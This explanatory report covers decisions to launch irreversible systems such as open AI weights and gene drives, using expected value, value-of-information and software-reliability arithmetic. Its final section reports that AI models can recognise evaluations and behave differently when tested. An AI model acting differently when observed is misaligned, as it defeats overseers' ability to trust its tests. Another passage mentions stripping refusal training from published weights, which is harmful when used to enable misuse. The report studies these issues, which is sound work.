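# Deciding whether to launch when safety is unproven and the launch cannot be undone

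## The launch decision and its basic terms

A launch is an action whose worst effects nobody could reverse, such as releasing, switching on or firing something. The people in charge often expect it to do good and think it is probably safe, but cannot prove that it is. They can go ahead, wait, or give up the plan. Economists, philosophers, doctors and engineers have developed rules for such choices, but the rules sometimes conflict.

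Such launch decisions differ from ordinary gambles because the possible harm is permanent, the evidence on safety is incomplete, and delay has drawbacks. The problem would be much easier if any one of these were not true. If people could undo the harm, they could launch and correct problems as they appeared. If they knew whether the launch was safe, they would have no risk to weigh. If waiting had no drawbacks, they could keep gathering evidence for as long as they liked.

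### Three examples

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to compute its answers. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how people use the model, fix its faults and withdraw it. Publishing the weights ends that control, because anyone can then download a copy, alter it and run it elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Misuse is among the document's main concerns. A skilled team can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and republish the altered version, which people without that skill can then use.

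A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so an animal carrying it passes it on to nearly all of its offspring instead of half. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria and dengue. *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive* (Courtier-Orgogozo, 2025) cites modelling in which a small release reaches every member of a wild population within 10 to 15 generations, which is a couple of years for many insects. Unlike insecticide, a drive is likely to keep spreading after the releases end, and it may cross into other populations or related species. As of 2025, nobody had released one in the wild.

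Some people have feared that starting a new particle collider could create an object, such as a microscopic black hole, that would grow and consume the Earth. Physicists have rejected this fear on theoretical and observational grounds, but if they were wrong, no one would survive to repair the damage.

### Degrees of irreversibility

The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, measured by what it would cost to restore the earlier condition. In a broader sense every act is irreversible, because time runs one way. Sunstein's example is a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska, after which people can never regain the use of the oil they would have had in those years. This sense is too broad to distinguish one decision from another. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) also counts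 a loss as irreparable when something can be done about it but not enough. Restoration can also look complete when it isn't. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that a new forest may grow where farmers cleared an old one and look just like it, yet differ in its ecology.

Publishing a model's weights is almost irreversible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites can take a model down, which significantly hinders many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

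Whether a gene drive can be reversed depends on its design. A mass release of unmodified animals could in principle reverse an underdominance drive, a type that tends to die out when its carriers are rare. *Modeling the mutation and reversal of engineered underdominance gene drives* estimates that if each genetic construct in the drive lowers its carriers' fitness by 5 percent, the release must be about 1.75 times as large as the entire wild population. For drives that copy themselves, researchers have proposed a second drive to overwrite the first. But *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, a review of European rules on modified insects, warns that this might neither restore the original genome nor fully repair the ecological effects. Courtier-Orgogozo describes a cage experiment in which researchers released males carrying an "anti-drive" gene every three or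 four days for several weeks. The releases stopped the drive from spreading, but it was still present after more than 200 days.

Irreversible harm justifies great caution only if it is also large. Losing a wisdom tooth, as Sunstein remarks, is irreversible too. A simple calculation can combine the harm's size and permanence into one number, the loss. If a clean-up would work, the loss is its cost plus the damage done in the meantime. Otherwise, the loss is the damage for as long as it lasts.

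### Launch, hold and abandon

Holding means not launching now but keeping the ability to launch later, while abandoning means giving up the launch for good. On any given day the two look the same from outside, since nothing happens in either case, but a hold can still end in a launch or in abandonment. A launch rules out both holding and abandoning.

In July 2025, OpenAI put a hold on an open-weight model that it had planned to publish the following week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests and, as Gizmodo reported, added that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Less than four weeks later, on 5 August, the company released the model in two sizes, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI said that versions fine-tuned for harm had not reached its thresholds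 for high capability.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) analyzes a close parallel in medicine, where a doctor can withhold treatment, test further, or treat at once. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, test between the two, and treat above the higher one. Testing corresponds to a hold with a purpose. A hold during which nobody learns or improves anything is harder to defend, because it brings the harms of delay with little benefit to offset them.

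### States, probabilities and expected value

A state of the world is a way things might be that matters to the choice but is not determined by it. The simplest model of a launch has two states, one in which the launch is safe and one in which it is unsafe, meaning that going ahead would cause the permanent harm. The people deciding do not know which state they are in, so they assign a probability *p* to the launch being unsafe and 1 − *p* to it being safe. Nobody can repeat a one-off launch many times to measure how often it causes harm, so *p* is usually a degree of belief, though good evidence should shape it.

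The expected value of an option is its average value across the states, weighted by their probabilities. It equals the sum of the option's value in each state times the probability of that state.

Probabilities should move when evidence arrives. The probability before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. For evidence *E*:

P(unsafe | *E*) = P(*E* | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ [P(*E* | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(*E* | safe) × P(safe)]

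The vertical bar means "given". The probability of being unsafe given this evidence is the probability of both being unsafe and seeing this evidence, divided by the probability of seeing this evidence at all.

Suppose the prior risk is 5 percent, and a warning sign appears in 80 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. Of 1,000 systems, 50 are unsafe, and 40 of those show the sign. The other 950 are safe, and 95 of those show it too. So 40 of the 135 systems that show the sign are unsafe, which makes the posterior risk about 30 percent. Seeing the sign raises the risk about sixfold, even though most systems that show it are safe.

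### The standard example and the risk threshold

In the standard example, launching gains 10 units if it is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe, while abandoning the launch yields 0.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10 | −100 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 |

Write *G* for the gain and *L* for the size of the loss. The expected value of launching is then

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* = *G* − *p* × (*G* + *L*)

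With the numbers filled in, this is 10 − 110*p*, so each percentage point of risk takes away 1.1 units. Launching and abandoning are equally good when the expression equals zero. Solving for *p* gives the risk threshold, the probability of harm above which launching is worse than not launching:

*p*\* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*) = 10 ÷ 110 = 1/11, or about 9.1 percent

At a risk of 20 percent, the launch has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so abandoning is better. A launch that is 80 percent likely to be safe can therefore still be a bad choice. At 5 percent, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so launching is better. The warning sign described above would change that decision, because it raises the risk from 5 percent to about 30 percent and lowers the expected value from 4.5 to about −22.6.

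The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is 50 percent when the two are equal and about 0.1 percent when the loss is a thousand times the gain.

Doctors use the same rule in another form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. For a launch, *B* is the gain of 10 if it is safe and *H* is the loss of 100 if it is not. The formula then requires a probability of safety above 90.9 percent, or a risk below 9.1 percent.

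Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting, which is an easy mistake to make with launches. Suppose that 20 percent of systems have a dangerous flaw, and that half of the flawed ones would actually do harm. The probability of harm is then 10 percent, and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Using the 20 percent chance of a flaw gives the same answer if the payoff of a flawed system is averaged to (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45 = −1. But combining the 10 percent with the −45 counts the one-in-two chance of harm twice. The result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 45 = 4.5, which makes a launch that should not go ahead look acceptable. Anyone who states a risk threshold therefore has to say whether *p* is the chance of a flaw or the chance of harm.

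The rule also requires gains and losses to be measured on a common scale, which some people reject. Sunstein describes a view from environmental ethics that losing a species differs in kind from losing money, so a single scale distorts what people care about. On that view, the units in the table contain an unstated moral judgement. Someone who accepts a common scale can still weigh harm more heavily than benefit, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor to their formula for patients who do. In the standard example, counting the loss double lowers the threshold to 10/210, or 4.8 percent, so the launch with a 5 percent risk no longer qualifies.

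### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold compares launching now with never launching. At a risk of 5 percent, launching beats abandoning by 4.5 units, but holding might be worth more than 4.5. At 20 percent, the threshold rules out launching today but gives no reason to abandon if the risk might fall. The OECD chapter criticizes ordinary cost-benefit studies for the same now-or-never comparison, which omits what people could learn by waiting. The threshold also omits later launches. Tse and colleagues note that small risks add up across releases: ten independent launches, each with a 5 percent risk, together have a 40 percent chance of at least one disaster.

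The calculation also leaves out how much might still be learned. A risk that everyone agrees is 5 percent and a risk that is equally likely to turn out to be 0 or 10 percent both give an expected value of 4.5. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, proves more generally that spreading the possible outcomes more widely around the same average doesn't change the value of deploying at once, and either raises the value of deferring or leaves it the same.

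The formula also needs a single number for *p*, and sometimes nobody can responsibly supply one. Courtier-Orgogozo described the ways a gene drive could go wrong but didn't assign them probabilities, because these are so hard to estimate.

Other people's actions can change every entry in the table. The 0 for abandoning assumes that nobody else will launch something similar. If an equally capable model is already available to download, publishing another adds little risk, so Bengio and colleagues discuss assessing a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what already exists. Rivalry can also lead people to cross the threshold knowingly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which, under some conditions, a competitor launches at an expected loss to keep the other from winning.

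Harm caused by delay is missing too. The 10 units measure the difference between a safe launch and none, so they cover what people forgo if the launch is abandoned, but not what they lose during a hold. For a malaria drive that works, those losses would include the people who fall ill in the meantime. For open weights, a letter that Microsoft (2026) published names the start-ups, universities and public institutions that could build on advanced models without training their own. Some of these losses are as permanent as the harm the hold is meant to prevent. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions too early may be unrecoverable, but warming and its damage grow while governments wait to learn more.

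## What a safety test is worth and when to stop testing

In the standard example, abandoning the launch is better than going ahead when the risk is 20 percent, but four times out of five the abandoned launch would have been safe. A safety test can let some of those safe launches go ahead. It can also prevent some unsafe launches when the risk is low enough that people would launch without testing. The value of information is how much expected value increases when people can learn something before choosing.

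### Perfect information

An infallible test would show the launch to be safe 80 percent of the time, and people would then launch and gain 10. The other 20 percent of the time, they would abandon the launch and get 0. The expected value of deciding with the test is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Without the test it is 0, so the expected value of perfect information is 8. No real test of the same question can be worth more than that, so 8 is the most anyone should spend on testing.

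At a 5 percent risk people would launch without a test, for an expected value of 4.5. An infallible test would raise this to 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so it would be worth 5. That is the loss it would prevent, 0.05 × 100. In general:

Value of perfect information = the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *G* and *p* × *L*

Perfect information is worth the most, about 9.1 units, at the risk threshold of 9.1 percent, where the two quantities are equal. It is worth less far from the threshold in either direction, because people are less likely to choose wrongly or lose less when they do.

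*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists three ways decision theorists have measured this value: the expected gain in money (Schlaifer, 1959), the expected gain in utility (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) and the most that a person should pay for the information, which Howard used in the 1960s. All three agree when people care only about the average outcome, as the standard example assumes, but they can differ for someone who dislikes risk.

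### An imperfect test

Suppose a test passes 90 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones (its false-pass rate). Of 1,000 proposed launches with a 20 percent risk, 800 are safe and 720 of those pass. The other 200 are unsafe and 40 of those pass. So 40 of the 760 that pass are unsafe, a risk of 5.3 percent. That is below the threshold, and launching is worth 4.2. After a failed test, the risk is 67 percent and people abandon the launch.

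Write *a* for the share of safe systems that pass and *f* for the rate of false passes. If people would abandon without the test, its value is

(1 − *p*) × *a* × *G* − *p* × *f* × *L* = 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 7.2 − 4 = 3.2

or zero if the expression is negative. The test falls 4.8 short of perfect information. Safe systems that fail account for 0.8 of the shortfall and false passes for the other 4, so a developer with money to improve the test should usually spend it on catching more unsafe systems.

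If the rate of false passes is *f*, the test is worth 7.2 − 20*f*, which reaches zero at 36 percent. Above that rate the test is worth nothing, because people would abandon the launch whether it passed or failed. At 40 percent, for instance, a pass still halves the risk from 20 to 10 percent, but 10 percent is above the threshold.

How much a test is worth also depends on the risk beforehand. Failing this test is the same evidence as the warning sign in the earlier example. At a prior risk of 5 percent, the test is worth about 3.1 because it stops launches that would otherwise go ahead. The result cannot change the decision if the prior risk is below 1.2 percent, where people would launch even after a failure, or above 31 percent, where they would abandon the launch even after a pass. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for treating a patient define the same kind of range.

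### Free evidence

The test above never makes the decision worse. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, this is true of free evidence in general. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof compares choosing an act now with choosing one after seeing a result *e*. Someone who has seen the result can still take whatever act they would have taken without it, so for every result the best act is at least as good as that one. Averaging over the results gives

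Σ P(*e*) × max EU(act | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EU(act | *e*) = max EU(act)

where EU is expected utility and "max" picks the best act. On the left, people may choose a different act for each result. On the right, they must settle on one act for all of them. In the standard example, launching is worth 4.2 after a pass and −63.3 after a failure, which averages to −12. Abandoning is worth 0 either way. Taking the better act each time gives 4.2 after a pass and 0 after a failure, for an average of 3.2. The inequality is strict whenever some result would change the choice.

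Evidence is "free" in this sense only if gathering it costs no money, takes no time that matters, and does not change the outcomes of the acts. A field trial of a gene drive is not free, because it could start the spread that people want to learn about. The proof also assumes that people update by Bayes' rule and will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the conclusion is false as Good stated it, because it depends on presuppositions that can fail. One of these is that people have precise probabilities, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people who lack them.

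### Why a little information may be worth nothing

A safety test that cannot make the launch decision worse may still not improve it. Suppose a test gives the right answer with the same probability *a* for safe and unsafe systems. At 50 percent it is no better than a coin toss. If the prior risk is 20 percent, the test's value is 28*a* − 20, or zero if that is negative, so the test is worthless unless it is right more than 71 percent of the time. At 75 percent it is worth 1, and at 90 percent it is worth 5.2.

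Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general version of this result in 1984, showing that under certain conditions the marginal value of information is zero when people start with none. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain why. With no information, people take the same action whatever the signal shows. A very slightly informative signal makes some results a little more likely in one state and others a little less likely. But people still take nearly the same action after every result, so these shifts cancel out. People therefore will not buy information in small quantities, and a small change in its price can move them from buying a lot to buying none.

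The same thing can happen when people count information in whole tests. At a prior risk of 35 percent, one run of the test that wrongly passes 20 percent of unsafe systems is worth nothing, because the risk after a pass would still be 10.7 percent, which is too high to launch. Two independent runs, with a launch only if the system passes both, are worth 3.9. An evaluator who judged each run separately would reject the first and so miss the value of doing both.

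The result has exceptions. If people are exactly at the risk threshold, even the slightest evidence can change their choice and so has value. A test that rarely gives a conclusive result can also have value. Suppose that 1 percent of safe systems yield a proof of safety and that the test otherwise shows almost nothing. At a 20 percent risk, this test is worth 0.8 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.08. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, builds on this kind of case. Whitmeyer measures the quantity of information by how far it is expected to move people's beliefs, and assumes that they get the most useful information of each quantity. The first small amount then always has positive value, and each further amount adds no more than the one before. If people get the least useful information instead, a small amount is almost always worthless. So a small testing budget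 can be worth spending on a test with some chance of a conclusive result, but not on one that can only change the estimate slightly.

### When to stop testing

Testers can usually decide after each result whether to run another test, rather than fixing the number in advance. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met this problem as US government analysts during the Second World War, and their work on it led the statistician Abraham Wald to invent sequential analysis, according to lecture notes co-written by Chase Coleman. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, gives a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator first decides how much risk of each of the two mistakes is tolerable, and those risks determine when to stop. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential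 Decision Problems*, instead derived the best stopping rule from the loss from a wrong choice and the cost of sampling.

Under the rule, people launch when the risk falls below a lower boundary, abandon the launch when it rises above an upper one, and test again while it is between the two.

The risk is easiest to update as odds. A risk of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4 that the system is unsafe. If the test results are independent given whether the system is safe, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 2/9, and each failure multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. One pass brings the odds to 1 to 18, a risk of 5.3 percent. A second brings them to 1 to 81, a risk of 1.2 percent, and raises the expected value of launching from 4.2 to 8.7. If both tests tend to miss the same flaws, the second pass lowers the risk by less.

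After the system passes one test, a second test is worth 3.3 before subtracting its cost, even though people would already be willing to launch. After the system passes two, a third test is worth nothing by itself. Even if the system failed it, the risk would rise only to 9.0 percent, just under the threshold, and people would still launch.

To find the boundaries, let *c* be the cost of one more test, including what people lose while they wait for it. The value *V* of being at risk *p* is the best of three options:

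*V*(*p*) = max { 0, 10 − 110*p*, −*c* + P(pass) × *V*(risk after a pass) + P(fail) × *V*(risk after a failure) }

The first is abandoning, the second launching and the third testing again. Testing again includes the value of any further tests that might follow. Solving the equation for the standard example gives these boundaries:

| Cost of each test | Launch below | Abandon above |
|---|---|---|
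| 1 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 40% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 17% |

When delay costs more, both boundaries move inwards, so people settle for weaker evidence before launching or abandoning. Take a system that starts at a 20 percent risk. At a cost of 1, it should be tested again after failing its first test, because the failure raises its risk to 67 percent, still below the 73 percent boundary for abandoning the launch. At a cost of 2, one failure is enough to abandon it. At a cost of 4, people should abandon the launch without testing. Following the boundaries at a cost of 1 is worth 4.3 after subtracting the cost of testing, about twice the 2.2 from running a single test.

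A larger loss lowers both boundaries, so people need more evidence of safety to launch and less evidence of danger to abandon. If the loss doubles to 200 and each test costs 2, they should launch below 1.7 percent instead of 3.4 percent, and abandon above about a third instead of 40 percent.

These boundaries stay fixed from one test to the next because each test is as informative as the last, but later tests can be less informative. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which a firm can adopt a new technology, reject it or pay for more information. As the firm learns, less uncertainty remains for another round to resolve, so the two boundaries move closer together.

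The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same between tests. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews and found that its reliability shifted even between recorded code updates. They estimate that after about five weeks, a forecast from old scores was uncertain by as much as the largest change they saw across any update. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden jumps. Still, a developer who delays launch for months after testing, while continuing to change the system, cannot give the old passes full weight.

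### Approving a treatment or waiting for a trial

Health economists use these methods in health technology assessment (HTA) to decide whether a health service should adopt a treatment when the evidence suggests a benefit but is uncertain. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (Eckermann and Willan, 2007) sets out three options: adopt the treatment without further evidence, adopt it and run a trial, or delay adoption and run a trial.

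Since the treatment already looks worthwhile, a trial helps only if it might show that the treatment does more harm than good. The trial's value is the loss it would avoid per patient, multiplied by the number of patients whose treatment could still change. But during the delay, patients go without a treatment that probably works. According to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of the analysis, waiting for a trial is best when uncertainty is high, patients lose little from the delay and results come quickly. Adopting the treatment during the trial is best when reversing the decision later would cost little.

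*The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (Eckermann and Willan, 2008) shows that, for an irreversible decision, delaying for a trial is better than adopting at once when the value of the trial's information exceeds its expected costs, including the benefit patients miss during the delay. Adopting during the trial is a serious option only if the decision can be reversed, and the costs of reversal make it less attractive. By the same rule, in the standard example at a 5 percent risk, waiting for a test is worthwhile if the test and the delay together cost less than 3.1. Testing after launch has no such benefit because a bad result would come too late to prevent the launch.

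The method can estimate the monetary value of a particular trial. Eckermann and Willan (2009), in *Globally optimal trial design for local decision making*, analyzed a trial comparing earlier and later attempts to turn a baby lying bottom-first in the womb, for decisions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. When each country designed the best trial for itself, the expected gain after costs was US$0.72 million. A single design across all three raised this to US$1.14 million, largely because each country can use the results without reducing their value to the others. The same reasoning suggests that when many parties share a launch's risks, each acting alone will pay for too little testing.

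Time reduces these values. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) points out that patients treated while a trial is running cannot benefit from its result, so counting them overstates the trial's value. Adopting a drug early can also prevent further evidence from being collected. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* notes that regulators increasingly license drugs while trials are still running, and that once a health service has adopted a drug, its manufacturer may have less reason to supply more data.

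### Tests that nobody acts on

All of these values depend on people looking at the evidence and acting on it, and neither is guaranteed. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four AI models a choice between deploying a system at once and first inspecting evidence about its safety. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and halting earned 0. If every problem led to a failure, free inspection would be worth 15 points more than deploying at once when a problem was 10 percent likely, and 105 points more when it was 70 percent likely. Yet that rise in probability increased the rate of inspection by at most 21 percentage points, although the models mostly explained their choices in terms of expected value. Severity and the charge for inspecting mattered far more. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always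 inspected when it was free and carried no further duties, but a charge of 60 points cut the rate to between 18 and 72 percent. When they did inspect, the models halted in at least 88 percent of the cases that called for it.

Organisations can fail to act on a test's results. Zhang and Esposito prove that if nothing can change in response to an evaluation, it has no value, however accurate or frequent it is, and the resources used on it are wasted. Even when change is possible, it can be slow. Reviewers scored interviews by Zhang and Esposito's interview agent in roughly fortnightly batches from March to August 2026, but updates that changed the live agent's behaviour went out only on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. A fault that reviewers found in late April could not be fixed in the live agent's code before mid-July.

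Willan and Eckermann (2010), in *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation*, criticize earlier work for assuming that every future patient will receive a treatment once the evidence favors it. For an irreversible launch, the greater danger is that the people in charge will ignore unfavorable evidence and launch a system that failed its test.

In the standard example at a 20 percent risk, suppose the decision-makers would launch despite a failed test with probability *q*. The expected value of testing and then deciding is 3.2 − 15.2*q*, which is negative when *q* exceeds about 21 percent. Decision-makers who would abandon the launch if there were no test, but would override a failed test more often than that, do better to abandon it without testing. If they would launch whatever the result, the expected value is −12 with or without the test.

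## How much safety tests and theoretical arguments can establish

A test that catches four out of five unsafe systems, like the one in the standard example, is a good test. Many dangerous systems do harm only rarely, or only in circumstances that the testers did not create, so they can pass hundreds of tests. Some launches allow no realistic test, and people have to judge them by theoretical argument.

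### A clean record

If a system fails with the same unknown probability *r* in every trial and the trials are independent, the probability that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, that is 4.9 percent, and with a higher failure rate it is lower. When a system completes 300 trials without failing, statisticians therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent.

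To find the bound for any number of trials, set the probability to 5 percent and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, which is called the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A clean record rules out high failure rates, but it does little to distinguish a low rate from zero. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses will get through 300 trials without a failure 97 percent of the time, so the trials are nearly worthless as a test for such a system. In the standard example with a prior risk of 20 percent, suppose that safe systems never fail and unsafe ones fail once in 10,000 uses. A clean record then brings the risk below the threshold only if an unsafe system would produce it less than 40 percent of the time, which takes about 9,200 trials.

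The amount of testing also has to grow with the amount of use. If any single use could cause the disaster, a failure rate of 1 percent makes disaster almost certain within a thousand uses. To show with 95 percent confidence that all *m* uses after launch together carry less than a 1 percent chance of disaster, testers must show that the failure rate is below 0.01 ÷ *m*, which takes 300 × *m* trials without a failure.

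### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation requires critical equipment on an airliner to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A limit this strict is reasonable for a large fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that 1,000 aircraft meeting the requirement would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

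By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One copy would need about 342,000 years, and 1,000 copies running at once would need 342 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

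A Bayesian calculation gives no easy way out. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about how often a program fails and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. An observer must see it run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more.

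Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed failures in a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each one. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and removing each one improves the system only slightly. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one.

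The obstacle is smaller for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3. Faster computers have since made such testing easier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that the main doubt is then whether the simulation reproduces real operation and correctly recognises a failure. They add that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it, and that their earlier paper is commonly misread as setting one numerical limit for all software.

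A system may be extremely safe even if nobody could show this in advance. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave scheduled air travel as an example of a remarkably safe activity that depends on critical computers. But the people who approved the first flights had no such safety record to consult. Littlewood and Strigini say that people in this position can go ahead with limited confidence, refuse, or openly set a less demanding requirement. They regard setting a lower requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by stretching the evidence.

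### What prior knowledge adds

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers built it and how similar systems have performed. This knowledge can support much stronger claims than testing alone, but it needs evidence of its own. If a developer's method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and people had no earlier opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of success. That leaves a risk of about 8 percent, even if the new product resembles the old ones.

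Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use such knowledge without claiming too much. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and assessors can seldom justify one. In the conservative method, they state only the beliefs they can defend, consider every prior that fits those beliefs, and report the least favorable result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives the lowest probability, given the tests so far, that the software will handle its next *m* tasks without failing.

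For example, suppose that assessors are 90 percent sure that a system has no dangerous fault, but will not guess how often it would fail if it had one. Before any testing, the highest risk consistent with this belief is 10 percent, just above the 9.1 percent threshold. After *n* clean trials, the probability of a failure in the next *m* uses is

0.1 × [(1 − *r*)ⁿ − (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *r*)ⁿ]

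where *r* is the failure rate of a faulty system. The least favorable *r* is low enough for the fault to escape the testing but high enough for it to appear in use. Choosing that *r* gives these results for a long run of tests:

| Use after launch | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| As much as in testing | 2.6% |
| 10 times as much | 7.3% |
| 1,000 times as much | 9.9% |

Testing can therefore justify a launch if later use will be ten times the use in testing, but not if it will be a thousand times as much. If later use equals the use in testing, the observer with no useful prior beliefs would put the risk at 50 percent instead of 2.6 percent. Most of the difference comes from the initial 90 percent, so the assessors need good evidence for it.

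Developers of self-driving cars want to do less test driving because it is slow and expensive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads. Evidence about an earlier version of the software can reduce the need for new tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for applying this evidence to a new version, but they require reason to believe the change was an improvement.

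### Flaws that every test misses

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred trials without a crash on dry roads put no limit on how often a car will crash on ice. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's failure rate depends on the setting in which it runs, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one setting and calculate its failure rate in a different one.

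The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so that one might catch a flaw another missed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 proposed launches are unsafe and that safe systems always pass. Of the 200 unsafe systems, 20 have a flaw that this kind of test can never reveal, and the other 180 each have a 20 percent chance of passing any given test. The risk that a system is unsafe is then 6.5 percent after one pass, 3.3 percent after two and 2.6 percent after three. It can never fall below 2.4 percent, because the 20 systems with the hidden flaw always pass. If 100 of the 200 had such a flaw, the risk would never fall below 11.1 percent, and no number of clean tests could justify a launch.

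Engineers have met the same problem when trying to make software safer through duplication. Separate teams each write a version of a program, and the system follows the majority. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so different teams are more likely to make mistakes on the same inputs.

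Longer testing may not reveal that the versions' failures are dependent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they took this as proof that the versions fail independently, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be hundreds of times too low.

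### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model may notice when someone is testing it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were testing it. Such a model's good behavior in tests may not carry over to real use, even if the tests resemble real use in every way the testers thought of.

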